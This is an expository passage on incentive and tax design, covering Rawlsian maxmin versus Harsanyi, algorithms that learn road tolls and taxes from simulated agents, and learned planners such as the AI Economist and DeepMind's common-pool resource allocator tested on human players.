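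Income shifting complicates the formula, because reported income can fall while people work as much as before. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, recalls Joel Slemrod's observation that part of the rise in Americans' personal income after the 1986 tax reform was shifted from corporate income. If a tax increase moves income from one taxed category to another, the government loses less revenue than the elasticity suggests. The government can also lower the elasticity by closing off ways to shift income.

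Most governments charge a separate rate on high incomes. Raising it brings in money only from the part of each income above the threshold, but people may reduce their whole income in response. If people above the threshold earn three times the threshold on average, two thirds of their income is in the top bracket, and the rate that raises the most money is $1/(1+1.5e)$. That is 73% with $e = 0.25$, the figure Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez gave for the United States in 2011, and 57% with the Finnish estimate of 0.5. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that 73% does not refer to the top federal income tax rate, and that the rate that collects the most money is not the most efficient one.

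### Who is worst off, and who can leave

The 80% rate depends on the worst-off person earning nothing. If the four-person example included only the three workers, the worst-off would earn 30% of the average, so $g$ would be 0.3 and the maxmin rate would fall to 74%.

People may also earn nothing by choice. The economist Richard Musgrave complained in 1974 that redistributing income favours people who like leisure, among them "recluses, saints, and (nonconsulting) scholars". Rawls replied that leisure could count as a primary good. Someone who chose not to work would then count as having a normal working day's worth of extra leisure, and would not be among the worst-off. He later wrote that those who "surf all day off Malibu" must support themselves. To apply this rule, a tax office has to distinguish people who can't work from people who won't, and Mirrlees's designer lacks that kind of information.

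Mirrlees also assumed that nobody could emigrate, though he said he would have preferred not to. If the highest earner in the example left because of the 80% tax, the grant would fall from 26.7 to 14.3. If this person could get a reward of 50 abroad, the designer would do best to set the rate at about 66%, which is just low enough to keep them and still funds a grant of 25.2. The threat of emigration lowers the tax rate a lot here but the grant only a little, because revenue changes slowly near its peak.

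The formula also works only if the designer announces a rate and keeps to it. Under the 80% tax, the four people earn 33.4 on average. Once they have done the work, a maxmin designer could take all their earnings and pay each of them 33.4, which would raise the worst-off person's income by a quarter. But if workers expected the same the following year, they would earn nothing, and there would be no grant.

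Nobody knows the elasticity exactly, so the designer also has to decide whether to risk setting the tax too high or too low. If it sets the tax at 80% when the best rate is 67%, the grant is 7% smaller than it could have been. If it sets the tax at 67% when the best rate is 80%, the grant is 5% smaller, and workers keep much more of their pay. This supports Rawls's advice that a society in doubt should err on the side of efficiency.

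### Harsanyi against Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi had used a thought experiment like Rawls's since the 1950s, but he thought people who didn't know their place in society would maximise their expected utility, which would make them utilitarians. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that it is irrational to judge every choice by its worst possible outcome. A New Yorker who did so could never cross a street, and would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home because the plane might crash.

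Harsanyi also objected to using the difference principle to allocate goods. In his example, a doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. The difference principle gives the dose to the cancer patient, because it always puts the worst-off person first, however small their gain and however large the loss to others.

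The same thing happens in the tax example. Raising the rate from 75% to 80% gives the worst-off person about \$230 more and costs the other three about \$6,200 in total. As the rate approaches 80%, the cost to the others for each extra dollar the worst-off person gains grows without limit.

Rawls had already answered part of this in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He wrote that maxmin as a criterion of fairness is "very different" from maxmin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he gave reasons for the first that did not rely on the second. On that view, the examples of the plane and the street do not count against the fairness criterion. Rawls also said that the criterion was for a society's basic institutions and not for doctors and their patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept, because a health service faces the doctor's choice several hundred thousand times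 when it decides which groups of patients to treat first. An income tax is certainly one of the basic institutions Rawls had in mind, so he could not have dismissed the \$230 example as too small in scale. He could have replied that nobody knows the peak of the Laffer curve precisely enough to set a tax that close to it.

Harsanyi still accepted maxmin as an approximation for designing taxes, because it requires few detailed comparisons of how much different people gain from money. He expected a utilitarian's top rate to be a little lower than the maxmin one. The difference is large in the four-person example, where a designer who adds up logarithms chooses 55% and a maxmin designer chooses 80%.

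Rawls's own refinement of maxmin, which economists call leximin, breaks ties. If two policies are equally good for the worst-off, the designer picks the one that is better for the second worst-off, and so on up. In the example, taxes of 60% and 93% fund the same grant of 23.9. A maxmin designer choosing between only these two would be indifferent, but a leximin designer would choose 60%, which gives the next person 28.9 instead of 24.4. Harsanyi's main objection still applies to leximin, because a cent for the worst-off still outweighs any loss to the others.

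Priority weighting answers it, but the designer then has to choose how steep the weights should be. A minimum income is another compromise, and people seem to like it. In laboratory experiments that the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began in the 1980s, groups had to agree on a principle for sharing income before members knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximise the average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose to make the minimum as high as possible. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum is the same kind of objective as the fishery's stock floor. The tax depends heavily on the level of the minimum. In the example, a minimum reward of 20 requires a tax of 47%, a minimum of 25 requires 65%, and no tax rate can guarantee more than 26.7.

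## Computing incentives by simulating the agents

Most of the taxes so far came from formulas, because each game was simple enough to write the agents' equilibrium as a function of the tax. A road network where traffic changes by the minute usually has no such formula, so the designer has to propose a toll, predict how drivers would respond, measure the result and try another toll. The designer can predict the response by simulating the drivers, and can use an algorithm to choose which toll to try next.

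### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

A designer can search for the best tax by changing it a little and moving in whichever direction improves the result, a method known as following the gradient. This works well when the designer's payoff, plotted against the tax, has a single smooth peak, but it can fail otherwise. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two identical roads, each of which takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. If the tolls differ by $d$, total travel time is $(1+d^2)/2$ when $d$ is at most 1, and 1 when $d$ is larger. A toll of 1.5 on one road and none on the other pushes everybody onto the untolled road. Changing the toll to 1.4 or 1.6 makes no difference, so the search stops there, with total time at twice its minimum.

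The agents' response to an incentive can also change abruptly. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) gives an example with two roads whose travel times don't depend on traffic. If one takes 60 minutes and the other 59, all drivers take the quicker road until its toll exceeds the value of a minute of their time, and then they all switch.

Some games have several equilibria, so the designer doesn't know which one the agents will reach. Even finding one Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general, as Thoma and colleagues note, and the designer has to find a new one for every tax it tries. Ten possible toll levels on each of thirteen roads give ten trillion combinations.

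### Two nested loops

Mguni and colleagues, whose 2019 paper gave the general form of the designer's problem, also proposed a way to search for the best tax. In an inner loop, simulated agents learn to play the game under one tax. An outer loop then chooses the next tax to try.

The agents in the inner loop are reinforcement learners, programs that try actions, record the rewards and shift towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Each agent sees only its own reward, including the tax. Once the agents' behaviour settles, the designer treats it as the equilibrium and measures its own payoff. The agents then start learning again under a new tax.

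The outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. It uses the taxes tested so far to make a probabilistic estimate of the payoff from every untested tax, then tries the one with the largest expected improvement. It doesn't follow a gradient, so it need not get stuck where the payoff is flat. The designer needs to know what the agents want, such as short journeys, but doesn't need a formula for its own payoff. The tax can be a short power series, for example in the amount of traffic on a road, so that there are few coefficients to adjust.

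The designer waits for the agents to settle because otherwise their rewards would keep changing as they learned, and in general nothing would guarantee that the process converged.

### London roads and 2,000 agents

Mguni and colleagues first tested the method on Braess's network, where a new link makes everyone's journey longer. Without tolls, all the simulated traffic used the link. The designer learned to set a toll on it, which spread the traffic evenly.

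Mguni and colleagues then used a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads that represented part of London. Each agent controls a flow of traffic that it can split among routes, as a taxi firm directs its fleet, and all the traffic runs between the same two points. After 150 rounds of the outer loop, the designer had settled on tolls for three roads. They show the rise in the agents' total returns only as a curve, and don't say whether the returns are net of tolls.

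The only baseline is the same network without tolls. A harder test would have been a comparison with a version of the marginal-cost toll that charges each fleet for the delay it causes the others. The method assumes that the designer knows the agents' costs, which the designer would also need to know to calculate that toll.

The London designer aims to spread traffic evenly, which can be a poor proxy for reducing travel time. In the earlier example of a motorway and a parallel street, total travel time is 0.75 without tolls and about 0.72 at best. An exactly even split also gives 0.75, so achieving it would not reduce total travel time.

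In the other experiment, 2,000 agents choose where to locate. Places differ in attractiveness, crowding makes a place less attractive, and moving reduces an agent's payoff. The designer, like the taxi firm in the first section, wants the agents to match a target distribution. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Each agent responds to the density of agents around it, not to each of the other 1,999, which keeps the simulation manageable. In the one-shot version, the average divergence fell almost to zero within 200 evaluations. In another version, the target changed over three time steps, and the agents roughly followed it.

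Neither of these designers is welfare-targeted, and Mguni and colleagues don't simulate the fisheries or oligopolies on their welfare-targeted list.

### A lemma that needs a restriction

The method relies on potential functions. If a game has one, an equilibrium can be found by maximising that single function, and there are proofs that learning agents converge. Mguni and colleagues state in a lemma that a game with a potential function still has one after the designer adds any tax of their general form. The lemma and its proof are the same in the published paper and in their preprint.

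As stated, the lemma is false. Suppose two players each choose rock, paper or scissors and their rewards are zero whatever they do, so that any constant is a potential function. The designer then pays the winner 1 and charges the loser 1, applying the same rule to both players as the lemma requires. For any pair of moves, at least one player would do better by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. But a game with finitely many moves and a potential function always has a pure equilibrium, because neither player can gain by leaving the moves where the function is highest. The game with payments therefore has no potential function.

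The proof is wrong because it adds the payment to the old potential function and checks the sum only for player 1. The sum tracks player 1's gains correctly, but player 2's payment has the opposite sign.

The lemma becomes true if the taxes alone form a game with a potential function. A tax of 3 per boat meets this condition, because subtracting $3(x_1+x_2)$ from the lake's potential function gives a potential function for the taxed game. So does a toll that depends only on the traffic on its road, such as the marginal-cost toll, if each driver is negligibly small.

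It is less clear whether the proof covers the London experiment, because its agents direct whole fleets. Suppose two fleets of different sizes pay a toll per car. If the toll rises linearly with traffic, a potential function still exists. If it rises with the square of traffic, one generally doesn't, because an extra car from the small fleet changes the large fleet's incentives by a different amount than an extra car from the large fleet changes the small fleet's. The London tolls were fifth-order power series. The simulated agents settled anyway, but the proof may not explain why.

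The paper's claim that equilibria change continuously with the tax has a similar problem. Its definition of continuity requires only that a tax change of a given size has a bounded effect, which is true whenever the agents' choices are bounded. The 60-minute and 59-minute roads meet that definition even though all the traffic switches at once. Mguni and colleagues also treat the local maxima of the potential function as the only equilibria, although there can be others. This matters less, because Slade showed that the other equilibria are generically unstable, so learning agents are unlikely to stay at them.

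### Which equilibrium the agents reach

In the earlier example of two drivers who each live beside a different road, the marginal-cost toll leaves two equilibria: both drivers take their nearby roads and spend 2 hours in total, or both take their far roads and spend 5.8. Simulated drivers might learn to take the nearby roads while real drivers keep taking the far ones, and the toll would then perform much better in the simulation than in the city.

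A temporary discount can get the real drivers to switch roads. Suppose the authority cuts the toll on road A from 1 to 0.8. Driver 1 lives beside A but has been taking the far road at a cost of 2.9. Sharing A now costs 2.8, so driver 1 switches. Driver 2 then finds A crowded and moves to the empty road nearby. When the discount ends, neither driver gains by switching back.

Mguni and colleagues suggest a more general method, in which the designer changes the rewards that agents see while learning but not the set of equilibria. At each step, an agent receives the discounted current value of some function and gives back its previous value. Over an unlimited run, these payments cancel except for a starting term, which Mguni and colleagues treat as a constant, so no strategy gains from them overall. The outer loop can then search for the function that leads the agents to the best equilibrium.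 Mguni and colleagues do not test this method in either of their experiments.

Later methods choose an equilibrium in other ways. In *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) use the equilibrium that the simulated agents reach by learning when the equilibria are separate points. When the equilibria form a continuous set, they assume that the agents make small errors, which leaves only one equilibrium.

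### Adjusting the tax while the agents learn

Liu and colleagues remove the inner loop, so the agents and the designer each take one step at a time. The designer still has to estimate how the equilibrium would respond to a tax change, even though the agents haven't reached equilibrium.

In the lake example, when both fishers send $x$ boats and pay a tax of $\tau$ per boat, neither wants to change its fleet if $12 - 3x - \tau = 0$. Raising the tax by 1 lowers the left side by 1, and cutting each fleet by a third of a boat brings it back to zero. This response is the same at any fleet size, so the designer can calculate it without waiting for the fishers to settle. In most games the response depends on the agents' current choices, so early estimates are inaccurate, but they improve as the agents approach equilibrium. For this to work, the designer's steps must shrink faster than the agents'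 steps.

In a test with 100 polluting firms, each with its own emission tax, this method took 2.09 seconds. Two methods that solved for the equilibrium before every tax change took 11.29 and 71.56 seconds. The new method needed more steps (813, against 626 and 519), but each step was much quicker. Liu and colleagues also set tolls on 20 roads in a model of the Sioux Falls road network. The method fails there after a few steps unless the simulation keeps moving a few drivers onto every route, because the learning rule multiplies each route's share of traffic by a factor, so a share that reaches zero can never recover.

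The proof assumes a single stable equilibrium and a designer's cost that is strongly convex in the tax. Strong convexity rules out flat stretches like the one on the two identical roads. Without convexity, the method may find only a local optimum.

### Charging for the harm observed today

Maheshwari and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. Their designer measures the harm that each choice currently does to others and moves the tax part of the way towards it:

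$$p_{k+1} = (1-\beta_k)\,p_k + \beta_k\,e(x_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the tax at step $k$, $x_k$ the agents' current choices, $e(x_k)$ the harm from a little more of each choice, and $\beta_k$ the step size. For a road, $e$ is the marginal-cost toll at the current traffic level. If the process stops, the tax equals this marginal harm at the equilibrium, so it is the corrective tax.

Suppose the authority on Pigou's two roads starts with a toll of 1.5 on the short road, so nobody uses it. Small changes in the toll have no effect, so a gradient method would stop. But an empty road causes no delay, so this rule lowers the toll. Each step cuts it by a tenth, to 1.35, 1.22, 1.09 and then 0.98. Drivers then begin to return, and the toll continues down to the optimum of 1/2.

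The designer needs to know only how traffic is flowing and how steeply delays rise with traffic, not how drivers learn. The tax must change more slowly than the drivers adapt, and each tax must lead to only one equilibrium. For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence only when the process starts near the optimum.

The rule also fails if the authority can charge on only some of the roads. In the motorway example, the best toll on the motorway alone is 0.25. The rule leads to a toll of 0.5, which puts half the traffic on each road and gives a total time of 0.75, the same as with no toll. Liu and colleagues' method can handle this case because it estimates how all the traffic will respond.

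### Tolls without the delay functions

Cui and colleagues consider an authority that knows even less. It can set tolls, wait for traffic to settle and see how many drivers use each road and how long each road takes to drive. It doesn't know how travel time would change with more traffic.

The algorithm learns this by making small changes to tolls. If one change raises a road's traffic from 0.50 to 0.51 of all drivers and its travel time by 0.01 hours, the delay rises by 1 hour per unit of traffic, and the marginal-cost toll at that level is about 0.5. The authority joins such points with straight lines to form a toll schedule for each road. When drivers have a clear favourite route, a small change may not make any of them switch, so the algorithm adjusts tolls until some drivers are about to. It stops when none of the tolls that are still uncertain could change any driver's route.

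Every toll rises at least slightly with traffic, to prevent sudden jumps. On the 60-minute and 59-minute roads, a flat toll on the quicker road moves everyone or nobody, whereas a toll worth 2 minutes times that road's share of traffic splits the drivers evenly.

Cui and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of experiments needed. Suppose there are 13 roads, each taking at most an hour, and the slope of each road's delay changes by at most 1 across the whole range of traffic. Getting within six minutes of the lowest possible average journey time would then take at most about 20,000 rounds, or 55 years at one round a day. A real network might need far fewer. Still, New York will take six years to raise its charge from \$9 to \$15, so an authority would have to run most of these experiments on simulated drivers.

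### A network that proposes the tax

The methods described so far all start from scratch for each new game. Thoma and colleagues instead train a neural network that takes a description of a game and outputs the payments. They attach it to a second network, already trained to predict equilibria, and pass the gradient back through the second network to improve the first.

Nash equilibria can appear and disappear as payments change, so Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. A game can have many correlated equilibria, but they form a convex set, so a fixed rule can pick one. Thoma and colleagues pick the most random one, as measured by entropy. If they allow players a small tolerance for error,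 this equilibrium changes smoothly with the payments almost everywhere.

In one task, two players each choose a machine to run a job on, and the designer taxes them to make the last machine finish as early as possible. A typical job takes 1 unit of time. According to the equilibrium network, the taxes made the last machine finish 0.34 earlier on average and did no harm in 88% of cases. When an exact solver computed the equilibria, the improvement fell to 0.10 and the taxes were harmless in only 57% of cases. In another task, where an employer designs contracts for two workers, the employer's average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05 when computed with an exact solver.

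Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit errors in the second. Any designer who optimises against simulated agents runs this risk, since the search favours taxes whose effects the simulation overstates. The games were also small, with two players and up to 16 actions each, which gives at most 256 combinations. Ten players with 16 actions each would have about a trillion.

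| Method | When the tax changes | What the designer needs to know | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mguni and colleagues | After the simulated agents settle | The agents' rewards | A potential function |
| Liu and colleagues | At every learning step | How marginal rewards change with choices and taxes | A single stable equilibrium |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Slowly, while agents learn | The marginal harm at current choices | A single equilibrium, and a tax on every harmful choice |
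| Cui and colleagues | After traffic settles | Observed traffic and travel times | Negligibly small drivers |
| Thoma and colleagues | At once, after training | The game's payoffs | Players who follow a coordinator |

### Limits on the designer

A real designer may also have to keep a minimum number of drivers on a road, perhaps to protect the shops along it. If at least 60% of drivers must stay on Pigou's short road, the best toll falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and total time rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. This kind of limit is harder to enforce in a simulation, because the designer learns whether a toll meets it only after the agents have settled. Bayesian optimisation can handle this by subtracting a penalty from the payoff of any toll that misses the target. But where traffic changes abruptly with the toll, one toll may meet the target easily while a slightly higher one leaves the road empty.

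Yan and colleagues require that no agent be worse off, which adds a separate constraint for each agent. The designer can run the simulation once without taxes, record every agent's reward and reject any tax that leaves an agent with less. If the untaxed game has several equilibria, the designer must first choose one as the status quo. The London experiment reports only the agents' total returns, which can rise even if some agents lose.

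The choice of what to maximise can do more damage than either limit. A designer who rewards cooperation, assuming that agents who consider each other do better together, may not improve their welfare. On Pigou's roads, a driver cooperates by taking the long road, which spares others delay. Total time is lowest when half the drivers cooperate. A toll of 1 or more makes everybody cooperate, and every journey then takes an hour, as it did when nobody cooperated.

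## A learned tax planner and a learned resource planner

Two research groups have trained planners on simulated agents and then tested the resulting policies on people playing for money. One planner sets income taxes, and the other shares out a common pool.

### A small economy on a grid

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), published in April 2020 by researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard, presented the first version of the tax planner. Its economy has four workers who move around a grid collecting wood and stone. They can sell these materials to each other or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns 11.3 to 22.2 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action takes effort. A worker's reward falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less.

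Each worker is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Without taxes, the two least skilled workers learned to sell wood and stone, and the most skilled one learned to buy materials and build, though nobody programmed these roles. Incomes were very unequal.

The planner is also a neural network. A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, modelled on those of the US federal income tax. At the end of the period, it divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner observes the workers' coins, materials and trades but not their skill or effort, much like the tax authority in Mirrlees's theory.

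The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other's changes. An untrained planner sets tax rates almost at random, and workers who face very high rates early may learn that work is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the cap on tax rates from 10% to 100%.

### Equality times productivity

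The planner in the first version maximised equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one worker holds everything.

This product is really a weighted sum. Rank the $N$ workers from the poorest, who holds $x_{(1)}$ coins, to the richest, who holds $x_{(N)}$. Writing out the Gini coefficient and collecting terms gives

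$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,x_{(k)}.$$

With four workers, a coin counts 2 if the poorest worker holds it, 4/3 if the second poorest does, 2/3 if the third poorest does and 0 if the richest does. The planner benefits from the richest worker only through the tax they pay and the materials they buy. With two workers, the product is twice the poorer one's coins, which is a maxmin objective applied to income.

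The formula doesn't include effort. If the poorest worker earns five more coins but finds the extra effort as bad as losing six, the planner's payoff rises by 10 even though the worker is worse off. The objective therefore depends on the agents' incomes, which are only part of their rewards.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, the 2018 US federal rates, and a formula by Emmanuel Saez that calculates each rate from the spread of incomes and the elasticity of earnings. The learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax. The product of equality and productivity was therefore about 31% higher than with no tax, and it was 16% higher than with the Saez formula, the best of the three alternatives.

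On average, the learned schedule taxed the very highest incomes more than either the Saez or the federal schedule did, and it left the least skilled workers with more after redistribution. The most skilled worker learned to reduce its tax bill by alternating between periods of high and low earnings. This saves tax when some high brackets have lower rates than the ones below them, because a period of very high earnings puts more income into the lower-rate brackets. The learned planner still outperformed both other schedules despite this tax avoidance.

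### Testing the tax on people

Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to play the workers. The researchers had to simplify the game, so they removed trading, because no interface they tried was usable enough, and counted only building as effort. They used one of the better learned tax schedules, which they called "Camelback" after its shape, without retraining it for human players.

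In 51 games with 58 people, the learned tax schedule achieved about the same equality times productivity as the Saez and federal taxes, and significantly more than no tax. In a second batch of 60 games, the welfare measure gave more weight to workers who ended with fewer coins, and the learned schedule beat all three alternatives.

These results exclude 14 of the 125 games, in which the players together earned fewer than 1,000 coins. Zheng and colleagues attributed such games to bad connections and idle players. But total income was also one of the study's outcomes, so this filter would have removed the evidence if one of the taxes had badly discouraged work. Some people also trapped their rivals in corners or blocked their way to the materials, which the simulated workers never learned to do.

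### How the ranking depends on the objective

A revised version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), added a second objective, the workers' average utility with each worker weighted by the inverse of their pre-tax income. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a plain sum of utilities would weight everyone equally. For each objective, they trained a separate planner and chose the elasticity that worked best in the Saez formula.

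| Objective | Gain over Saez, four workers | Gain over Saez, ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The percentages in the first row are hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility would change the 8% without changing anyone's behaviour.

The order of the other taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat the federal rates on weighted utility, but the federal rates often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. This makes sense because Saez derived his formula for weighted sums of utility, which account for workers' effort. The free market always produced the most, so a designer who cared only about total income would have rejected all the taxes.

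In a simpler economy of 100 workers who each choose their hours once and don't affect one another, the planner learned almost the same rates as the Saez formula gives. The formula does worse in the larger game because the workers there trade. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, which only the most skilled worker earns, that worker buys less wood and stone, so their price falls. The two least skilled workers then lose income, although the new rate doesn't apply to them.

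The Saez formula ignores this effect. A standard regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3. In the flat-tax formula for a maxmin designer, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the rate from 53% to 25%. The learned planner instead taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and those between 160 and 510 relatively lightly.

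### What critics and later studies found

The journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), *The AI Economist*) warns that its conclusions are not meant for the real world. It also shows the planner's payoff swinging widely early in training. Rawat (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the objective and because the workers can respond only in ways that the game allows. For example, they can't emigrate or hide income. Most methods of this kind also lack a proof that they reach an equilibrium.

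Rawat describes a 2024 study by Mi and colleagues that increased the number of households to 10,000 and matched them to American data. All seven learning methods beat the older methods the study compared them with, and the households again learned to avoid tax. Zheng and colleagues had already reported such avoidance with four workers, although Rawat suggests that the smaller game could not have shown it.

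More recent simulations use language models as the taxpayers. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of a small language model different occupations and opinions, with skills drawn from American census data, and asked each how many hours to work. Another copy set the taxes by reading a summary of past results and proposing changes to the seven federal rates. Each simulated tax year lasted 128 steps so that the workers could adjust.

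The model's taxes raised measured welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule. Karten and colleagues found a schedule that raised it by 114% by searching around the model's solution. Another planner of this type, *TaxAgent* (2025), did better than the Saez tax in its own simulation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different simulations and Karten and colleagues tuned their comparison schedule to be hard to beat.

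We can probably learn little about real taxes from the 93% figure. The simulated workers judge whether they are satisfied with the tax, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so high that one badly chosen bracket halves a worker's utility. A planner can therefore gain a lot by matching the opinions written into the prompts. The welfare measure also divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax earnings. Someone with a utility of 100 and earnings of 50 contributes 2 to measured welfare. If a higher tax cuts their earnings to 40 and their utility to 90, they contribute 2.25, so measured welfare rises although the worker is worse off.

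### Sharing a common pool

The second planner allocates a shared pool of resources instead of setting taxes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, designed a four-player game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner divides some or all of it among the players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40% before going back into the pool, and an empty pool never recovers.

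If the planner hands out the whole pool each round, everyone can keep about 29% of what they receive indefinitely, because the other 71% grows back to the original amount. That gives the four players about 57 units a round between them. But if the planner always shares the pool equally, a player who keeps one more unit shrinks the next round's pool by 1.4 units, of which they would have received only 0.35. The other three players bear the rest of the loss, as the second fisher does in the lake example.

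Koster and colleagues compared the learned planner with fixed rules of the form

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool, $e_i$ is what player $i$ receives and $c_i$ is what they returned in the previous round. With $w = 1$ everyone gets an equal share. With $w = 0$ shares are proportional to past returns, so someone who returns nothing once gets nothing from then on and can never rejoin. A mixed rule used $w = 0.5$.

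### Training on copies of people

To train the planner, Koster and colleagues had people play 537 games under various rules and an early planner, then trained neural networks to imitate these players. Each network takes as input the offers to all four players, their previous returns and the size of the pool, and predicts how much a person in that position would return. Four of these simulated players played under the planner while it learned to maximise the total amount that players kept over 40 rounds, which is a utilitarian objective.

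The first experiment tested the result on 640 new people in 160 groups of four. Under each of the four mechanisms, 40 different groups played 40 rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be.

| Mechanism | Games in which the pool lasted | Games with all four still receiving a share at the end | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
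| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

The learned planner produced a surplus about 150% greater than the proportional rule did, the best of the fixed rules. The pool did not last significantly longer under the planner than under the proportional rule, but more players stayed in the game. Gini coefficients were low under equal shares because everyone earned little.

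The copies predicted these results closely, and they also predicted how people would respond to a rule that was not in the training data. Thoma and colleagues suspected that their planner was exploiting errors in its simulation, and a test on new people is the best check against that problem. Rawat, citing the 2025 review *Deep mechanism design*, also warns that models trained on past behaviour may fail if players know they are being modelled and act strategically.

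### The learned rule and a simpler one

The learned planner shared the pool more equally when it was full and favoured generous players when it was low. It excluded people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer to draw them back in.

Koster and colleagues condensed this behaviour into a single change to the fixed rules, making $w$ depend on the size of the pool:

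$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

They tested many values of the exponent on the copies and chose a large one, so the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. $w$ is 0.32 at 190 units, 0.10 at 180 and 0.002 at 150.

Suppose everyone receives 50 units, three players return 71% of theirs and the fourth returns nothing. The pool drops to 150. The fourth player then gets less than a tenth of a unit, and the other three get 50 each. If those three now return 90% of their shares, the pool recovers to 189 and the fourth player gets about 14 units and another chance to contribute. If the rule had readmitted this player when the pool was low, the offer would have been too small to make much difference.

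In the second experiment, groups earned similar surpluses under the simple rule and the learned planner, and smaller ones under the proportional rule. Earnings were most equal under the simple rule. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on 990 games and ran a third experiment with 80 groups for each mechanism. Groups earned a higher surplus under the new planner than under the simple rule, but it was divided less equally.

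Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. However, the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked, but told players under the learned planner only its objective, so the explanation may account for part of the preference.

In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. The surplus grew from game to game under the retrained planner and shrank under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had learned in advance that keeping 29% each would sustain the pool.

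All the players lived in Britain or the United States, and Koster and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of games in which a player dropped out. The planner also has more control than most regulators of a common resource. It decides how much each player can take from the pool, whereas a fisheries ministry has to stop boats from taking more than their quota.

### Many pools on a network

In real economies people often share several resources with different neighbours. Oin, Zou and Wang (June 2026) simulated this in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, using networks where each agent has its own pool and also contributes to its neighbours' pools. An agent that holds too little can't contribute at all. All the agents are simple programs that tend to copy more successful neighbours.

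Equal shares again led to collapse, with cooperation falling almost to zero. Proportional shares kept about half the agents cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner got nearly every agent to cooperate, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues also derived simple rules from their planner. When all agents have the same number of neighbours, the shares need only depend on how many resources are available, as in the four-player game. When some agents have many more neighbours than others, the shares must also depend on each agent's position. The rule has to keep agents with few neighbours from having too little to contribute, reward those in the middle for contributing, and redistribute from the best connected so that they don't accumulate most of the resources.

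### Who chooses the objective

In all these experiments the researchers decided what the planner should maximise. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from DeepMind, instead let the players decide, by training the planner to win their votes. People played an investment game in which they could keep their money or share it for everyone's benefit. They tried two ways of dividing the shared revenue, one designed by people and one by the planner, and then voted for one of them. The planner's rule compensated players who had started with less money and penalised those who contributed little.

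A planner that maximises votes can serve the majority at the expense of everyone else. Karten and colleagues saw this in a simulation where three language-model workers elected one of themselves to set the taxes each year. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than they had. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won and drifted when a poor one did.

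Another approach is to let players vote on the goal and leave the policy to the planner. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), including two members of the AI Economist team, call this Social Environment Design. In each round, players report which welfare objective they prefer, a voting rule combines their reports, and the planner chooses the policy that does best by the winning objective. The policy can move only a limited distance from its starting point in each round, and the next round begins where the last one ended. Their example is a game in which players pick apples, which never grow back in an area that has been stripped bare, and vote on whether the tax planner should pursue productivity or equality.

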